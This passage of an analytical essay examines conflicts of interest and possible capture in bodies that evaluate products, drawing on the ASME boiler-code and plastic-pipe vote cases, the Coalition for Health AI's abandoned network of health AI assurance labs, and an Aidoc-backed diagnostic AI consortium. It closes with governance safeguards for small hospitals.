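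McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 an important customer, Brooklyn Union Gas, switched to Hydrolevel's rival device, which included a short time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. James and some colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and together they planned a letter to ASME asking whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.

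ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who had helped to write it. Hardin treated the answer as "unofficial", which let him reply without consulting the rest of the subcommittee. He warned that with a time delay there was no positive assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. This didn't follow, because a manufacturer could allow for the delay by placing the device a little higher. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

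Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that the code did not prohibit time delays. James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, suggested a warning paragraph for the letter. Customers remained wary. After the Wall Street Journal reported on the dispute in 1974, ASME investigated and decided that all its officials had acted properly. James's part in the original letter became public only through testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel eventually sold everything, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

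The court held ASME liable because Hardin had appeared to act with its authority, even though ASME gained nothing from the scheme. It reasoned that only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse, and that excusing organizations for not knowing what their volunteers were doing would encourage them not to look. Three justices dissented, pointing out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to potentially crippling damages. That objection matters for small evaluation bodies, because a single lawsuit could close one. But ASME could have protected itself at little expense by having a second, disinterested person read any answer that affected a competitor.

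The other case concerned a vote at the National Fire Protection Association, a private body with more than 31,500 members that publishes the most influential electrical code in the United States. In 1980 a manufacturer asked it to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. One of the association's professional panels agreed, and the proposal then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Allied Tube* (1988) that the steel industry, which made almost all pipes for electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. The largest steel pipe producer recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director.

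Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. Few of the recruits had the technical documents needed to follow the meeting, and none spoke to explain their opposition. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. Without the 230 recruits, it would have passed by 390 to 164, with about 70 percent of the vote. The steel companies spent a little over $100,000 on fees and expenses, or about $435 a vote.

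The steel producer argued that many governments adopt the code as law, so its campaign deserved the same protection from antitrust suits as lobbying a legislature. The court disagreed, because no government had given the association official authority and some of those voting had a financial interest in the result. The association's board had found that the steel group got around its rules without breaking them. The court said obeying the rules was not enough if they failed to stop members with a stake in the result from biasing the process. It ruled only on the claim of immunity and left in place a jury award of $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

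The steel companies' concern about safety had some basis. Scientists had some reason to worry that plastic pipes would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that the producer partly believed this. Even a vendor that sincerely thinks a rival's product is dangerous can be the wrong company to judge it.

Neither case fully fits Carpenter and Moss's definition, because each involved one corrupted decision more than a lasting change of direction. ASME partly corrected its answer after about 13 months, and the 1984 electrical code allowed plastic pipes in buildings under three stories. But both cases show how little influence a company needs if it has one person in the right position or enough people at the meeting. Competing manufacturers brought both lawsuits, whereas a hospital that bought a worse product because of a rigged test might never find out.

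### The plan for a national network of labs

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) deliberately brought hospitals and technology companies together, so it risked capture from the beginning. It published its main plan in a medical journal, online in December 2023 and in print the next month. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) argued that the United States had no public system for evaluating health AI objectively, and proposed a network of labs that would test models and share the results widely. Two of its nine authors, Troy Tazbaz and Micky Tripathi, were federal health officials.

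The paper also considered government labs, commercial labs and testing by developers, and proposed starting with a few labs, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. But by March 2024 Brian Anderson, CHAI's chief executive, expected about 30 labs that year, as Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reported. CHAI would publish a report card on each model the labs tested, which Anderson compared to the product tests in Consumer Reports. A free, independent comparison of note-taking tools would have been very useful to a hospital like Artesia.

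CHAI's leadership had much less in common with Artesia, and nobody on its board represented a small hospital. The seven voting directors that CHAI (2024) announced included senior figures from Mayo Clinic, Duke and Stanford, and a Johns Hopkins professor who had also founded an AI company. The other three were Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a venture capital investor and the head of a digital medicine society. Tazbaz and Tripathi joined the board as nonvoting members.

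Vendors also had influence below the board. A Google executive co-chaired the advisory board for patients and communities. The chief technology officer of Abridge, which sells a note-taking tool, and a doctor from the University of California, San Diego, co-led the group that would decide how to measure generative AI. Abridge probably knew more about such tools than most hospitals did, which was a good reason to consult it, but making its executive a co-lead gave the company a say in how others would judge its own product.

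In March 2024 CHAI (2024) also named 24 founding partners. Seventeen were hospitals or hospital systems, nearly all of them large, and the others included Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft. Founding partners had a guaranteed seat on an advisory board that reported to the directors, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

The money came partly from the same organizations. Founding health systems including Duke, Mayo, Stanford and Johns Hopkins pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement obtained by Fierce Healthcare. Its report leaves unclear whether this was the total or the amount from each. One startup said some startups shared revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee. The terms are secret, but if the payments rose with a startup's sales, CHAI would have earned more whenever hospitals bought that startup's product.

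### The objections and the quiet end of the labs

Smaller companies objected almost immediately. Reader (2024) reported in Politico that universities were likely to host the labs, and that many of them were developing AI or working with technology giants that were. Julie Yoo, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, said some reviewers would be judging competitors of products from their own incubators. Punit Soni, who runs the startup Suki AI, warned of capture by the large companies.

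These critics had interests of their own, because Yoo's firm invests in startups whose products might have failed the labs' tests. But their objection was sound, since the plan would have let Mayo test a startup's heart model while developing a competing one. Anderson replied that startups should join if they wanted a say, and that CHAI would be a failure if only universities and big technology companies led it. CHAI promised dues on a sliding scale and said small rural hospitals could become labs too.

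CHAI also planned to address the conflict of interest. Its *Building Trust in Health AI* said that CHAI would certify labs under ISO 17025, an international standard for the competence and impartiality of testing laboratories, and that the labs' results would be public. But when about 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas in October 2024, they were still debating who would pay for the tests and how labs would disclose their conflicts. Some worried that a vendor that paid for a test might expect a stamp of approval, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. Attendees also disagreed over how rural hospitals would get access, and it was unclear whether reading the results would cost money. Anderson was telling reporters at the time that two labs would be running by the end of the year.

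Political opposition was growing too. At a House hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said the arrangement did not "pass the smell test". Jeff Shuren, head of medical devices at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), answered that CHAI and the agency did not work for each other. Tazbaz and Tripathi left CHAI's board that July. Late in the year, Miller-Meeks and three other Republicans asked the health department to withdraw its support. According to Fox, in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, they were especially troubled by the idea of fee-charging labs made up of competing companies.

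Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare that the plan collapsed near the start of 2025. CHAI made no announcement until June, and even then Anderson told a members' meeting that the labs were "not dead". By then CHAI had certified a partnership in which the company BeeKeeperAI tested heart failure models on data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai's in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. The partnership resembled one of the planned labs, but Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* pointed out that it could not test a model on a particular hospital's own patients. Most of CHAI's other new partners sold software for managing AI after purchase.

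CHAI says it abandoned the plan because it had misjudged demand. Anderson said the group had assumed that doctors and nurses would care most about tests before purchase, but that they turned out to want monitoring after deployment. This is plausible and fits Anderson's story of the wealthy hospital that was already spending millions on oversight.

But small hospitals may not have had the same needs as that one. A rich hospital can test a product itself before buying it, so it may well care more about monitoring. Independent hospitals, which do much less testing, would have gained most from someone else's results. If CHAI mostly heard from its large members, it could have abandoned the service that small ones wanted even if no vendor encouraged it to. In February 2025, around the time it dropped the labs, CHAI gave a board seat to Kyu Rhee, the head of the national association of community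 health centers, according to CHAI's *Coalition for Health AI Announces New Board Member* (2025). The appointment gave small providers a representative on the board, but probably too late to affect this decision.

An executive who had worked closely with CHAI gave a less flattering explanation, telling Fierce Healthcare that CHAI had rushed to promise specific products before its members agreed on what most needed doing. The unanswered questions in Las Vegas support this, since they show that CHAI still didn't know who its customers were a few months before it gave up on the labs.

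### The attack of October 2025 and what CHAI does now

In October 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the head of the FDA, Marty Makary, attacked CHAI in the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the Biden administration had given CHAI and its backers power to regulate startups, and compared this to putting Boeing in charge of airline safety. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, warned on X of a "regulatory cartel", according to *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation* in Becker's Hospital Review.

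The officials were right that large companies and hospitals had too much influence over a body that might judge their competitors, but wrong that it could regulate anyone. Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* reported that O'Neill had stressed to Politico that CHAI had no regulatory authority. The officials' attack can't have caused CHAI to abandon the labs, because CHAI had dropped them months earlier. The Republican letters of 2024 and the change of government might have contributed to that decision, although Anderson said that early meetings with the new administration went well.

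Microsoft and Amazon, both founding partners, then left CHAI, and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz gave up his board seat. Neither company publicly linked its decision to the attack. Anderson said that no hospitals left and that several health organizations joined, including Emory and the Iowa Primary Care Association. Losing two large vendors somewhat reduced CHAI's conflicts of interest.

CHAI has since concentrated on guidance. It published playbooks on managing AI, which more than 150 people helped write and which match a certification from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, according to HIT Consultant. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the certification is meant to suit small rural clinics as well as major health systems. The playbooks and certification may help a clinic organize its own checks, but they don't measure which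 note-taking tool makes fewer mistakes.

In July 2026 CHAI launched a project to help public health agencies try generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic donated licenses for as many as 2,000 users, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). The agencies get useful tools for free, but they will mostly learn how to use those two companies' products. On December 2 Healthcare Dive published an interview with Anderson about the "sandboxes" states are setting up, which are supervised programs for testing health AI. Anderson said the biggest obstacle is the lack of proof that the tools work (Hughes, 2026, *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*). CHAI had planned for the labs to supply that proof.

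### Whether anyone captured CHAI

| | ASME's letter, 1971 | The electrical code vote, 1980 | CHAI's labs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the body owed its users | An honest reading of the boiler code | A decision based on evidence | Independent test results before purchase |
| Shift toward an interested company | Yes, partly corrected a year later | Yes, partly reversed in 1984 | Possibly, since vendors avoided public report cards |
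| Intent and action by that company | Its executive helped to plan and write the inquiry | It admitted the plan in court | No public evidence |

Small hospitals lost out when CHAI dropped the labs. Large vendors may have gained, because public report cards could have shown that a small competitor's product was better. But no public document or testimony shows that Microsoft, Google or Amazon asked CHAI to drop the labs. Cost, weak demand among large hospitals, political pressure and poor planning could each explain the decision without any action by vendors.

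Startups and Republican lawmakers feared that big companies would use the labs to keep competitors out. If the companies planned to do that, they had a reason to keep the labs open, and the collapse was a defeat for them. Vendors may have wanted the labs or wanted to be rid of them, but so far the evidence supports neither account.

The public record shows that CHAI had serious conflicts of interest and failed to deliver its main project, but it doesn't show that a vendor captured it. Board minutes, or emails between directors and their employers, could still provide that evidence. James's role at ASME stayed hidden for four years, even through an internal investigation, until a witness described it to the Senate. The claim that CHAI favored its large members is easier to believe because it doesn't require a secret plan, but the evidence for it is also mostly limited to who sat on the board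 and which hospital Anderson chose to describe.

### A consortium built around one vendor

On August 11, 2026, twelve health systems and Aidoc, which sells AI for reading medical scans, announced the Diagnostic AI Consortium. The members, which include Northwell Health and Cedars-Sinai, treat nearly 20 million patients a year. They plan to design ways of using diagnostic AI, measure the effects on safety, quality and speed at their hospitals, and publish practices that any health system can adopt, according to Sutter Health's *Twelve U.S. Health Systems and Aidoc Unite* (2026). They expect to share their first results in 2027.

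Aidoc will supply the technical infrastructure, including the software that monitors AI programs after deployment, so it will help produce the evidence about its own products. This is an obvious conflict of interest, but it is harder to call it capture. Capture means turning a body away from its purpose, and this one may have been meant from the start as an open collaboration between twelve hospitals and a supplier to make better use of what the hospitals buy.

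The answer depends on what the consortium does next. If it describes itself as a user group for Aidoc's customers, a rural hospital can read its advice with that in mind. Aidoc's position will matter much more if the consortium begins to recommend standards for all diagnostic AI, because hospitals outside it will then rely on it as an evaluator. A standard might, for example, require monitoring features that only Aidoc's software offers. This could happen without anyone intending harm, because engineers naturally write requirements around the system they know. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires intent, so it would not cover this case, but a competitor with a better product would still lose sales.

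The announcement doesn't say who pays or who votes. The members' size is some reassurance, since they can check Aidoc's figures with their own radiologists and drop a product that performs badly. Aidoc also has a lot to lose if twelve well-known customers find a serious fault. But leaving would be expensive for a member that has built its daily work on Aidoc's system. The first results will be worth checking for a comparison with a rival's product, an analysis by someone outside Aidoc, and at least one finding that Aidoc would have preferred not to publish.

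### Safeguards and where buyers have tried them

The simplest safeguard is to let only buyers vote. SURF and the European banks' audit group are made up of users, and the GovAI Coalition keeps vendors off its procurement committee. Vendors can still answer questions and correct errors without a vote. Limiting votes to buyers would have kept McDonnell & Miller's vice president from interpreting the code as it applied to a rival's device. A waiting period before new members can vote would have stopped the steel companies' recruits from voting, because they had joined just for the meeting.

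For health AI, though, it can be hard to tell who is a buyer. Mayo, Duke and Stanford both buy and develop AI. A body could let them vote on most matters but exclude them from decisions about any type of product they sell or license. It would need every member to declare such interests in advance, since James shows what can happen when a committee relies on its members to speak up.

Reserved seats would help small members against large ones. In the example of ten large and fifty small hospitals, the large ones would have half the votes if votes were proportional to dues, but only a sixth if each member had one vote. With only a sixth, they might refuse to supply their data and analysts. A compromise is to require two majorities for important decisions, one among all members and one among the small ones. CHAI's appointment of Rhee was a weaker safeguard, because one director can object to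 a decision but can't block it. CHAI had earlier guaranteed advisory seats to its founding partners, most of which were already powerful.

Small hospitals also need help to use their seats. If a committee meets for two hours a month and a clinician's time costs $150 an hour, attending for a year costs a small hospital $3,600, more than the $3,000 it pays in dues. Paying that cost for a few small members would be much cheaper for a body than fixing a decision they would have opposed.

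Publishing methods makes influence easier to detect. SURF publishes its assessments of Copilot and other products, so Microsoft's competitors, customers and critics can look for mistakes. If ASME had published its reply with the names of everyone who worked on it, Hydrolevel would have seen within days that Hardin had helped write both the question and the answer. A body should keep its current test questions secret, but it can publish how it chose them, who scored the answers and who changed the passing score.

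Few evaluators seem to publish dissents, though courts routinely do. If two of nine panel members think a tool is unsafe, hospitals should be able to read their reasons. A small hospital could learn from even a short dissent what to check for itself. Members with a grievance or a competing product might write dissents to damage a rival, so dissenters should follow the same rules on declaring interests as other members.

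Rotation limits how long one person or company can shape the results. James rose from vice chairman to chairman of the same subcommittee while Hydrolevel's complaint was open. But Gujarat's old rules required factories to change auditors, and many audits were still false. Auditors depended on factories for work, so moving to a different factory didn't change their incentives. Rotation also wastes experience, which a small body can't easily replace. It makes more sense to rotate committee chairs every two or three years than to keep replacing the testers.

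Finally, members are safer if they can get a second opinion. Several organizations now offer something similar to parts of CHAI's original plan. According to Fierce Healthcare, the American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a lab to validate predictive AI for heart disease, and URAC, an accreditor, and the Consumer Technology Association have announced certification programs. Rival bodies can expose each other's mistakes. For example, Moody's ratings helped researchers see how S&P's ratings changed when issuers began to pay for them.

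Competition between evaluation bodies works badly when they compete for vendors, because a vendor can choose the most lenient one. Hospitals are better customers to compete for, since they have no reason to want a lenient test of a tool they haven't yet bought. Two shared bodies could also agree to repeat a fifth of each other's tests each year and publish any differences in the results. This would cost far less than running two complete programs, and a vendor that wanted to bias the results would have to influence both bodies.
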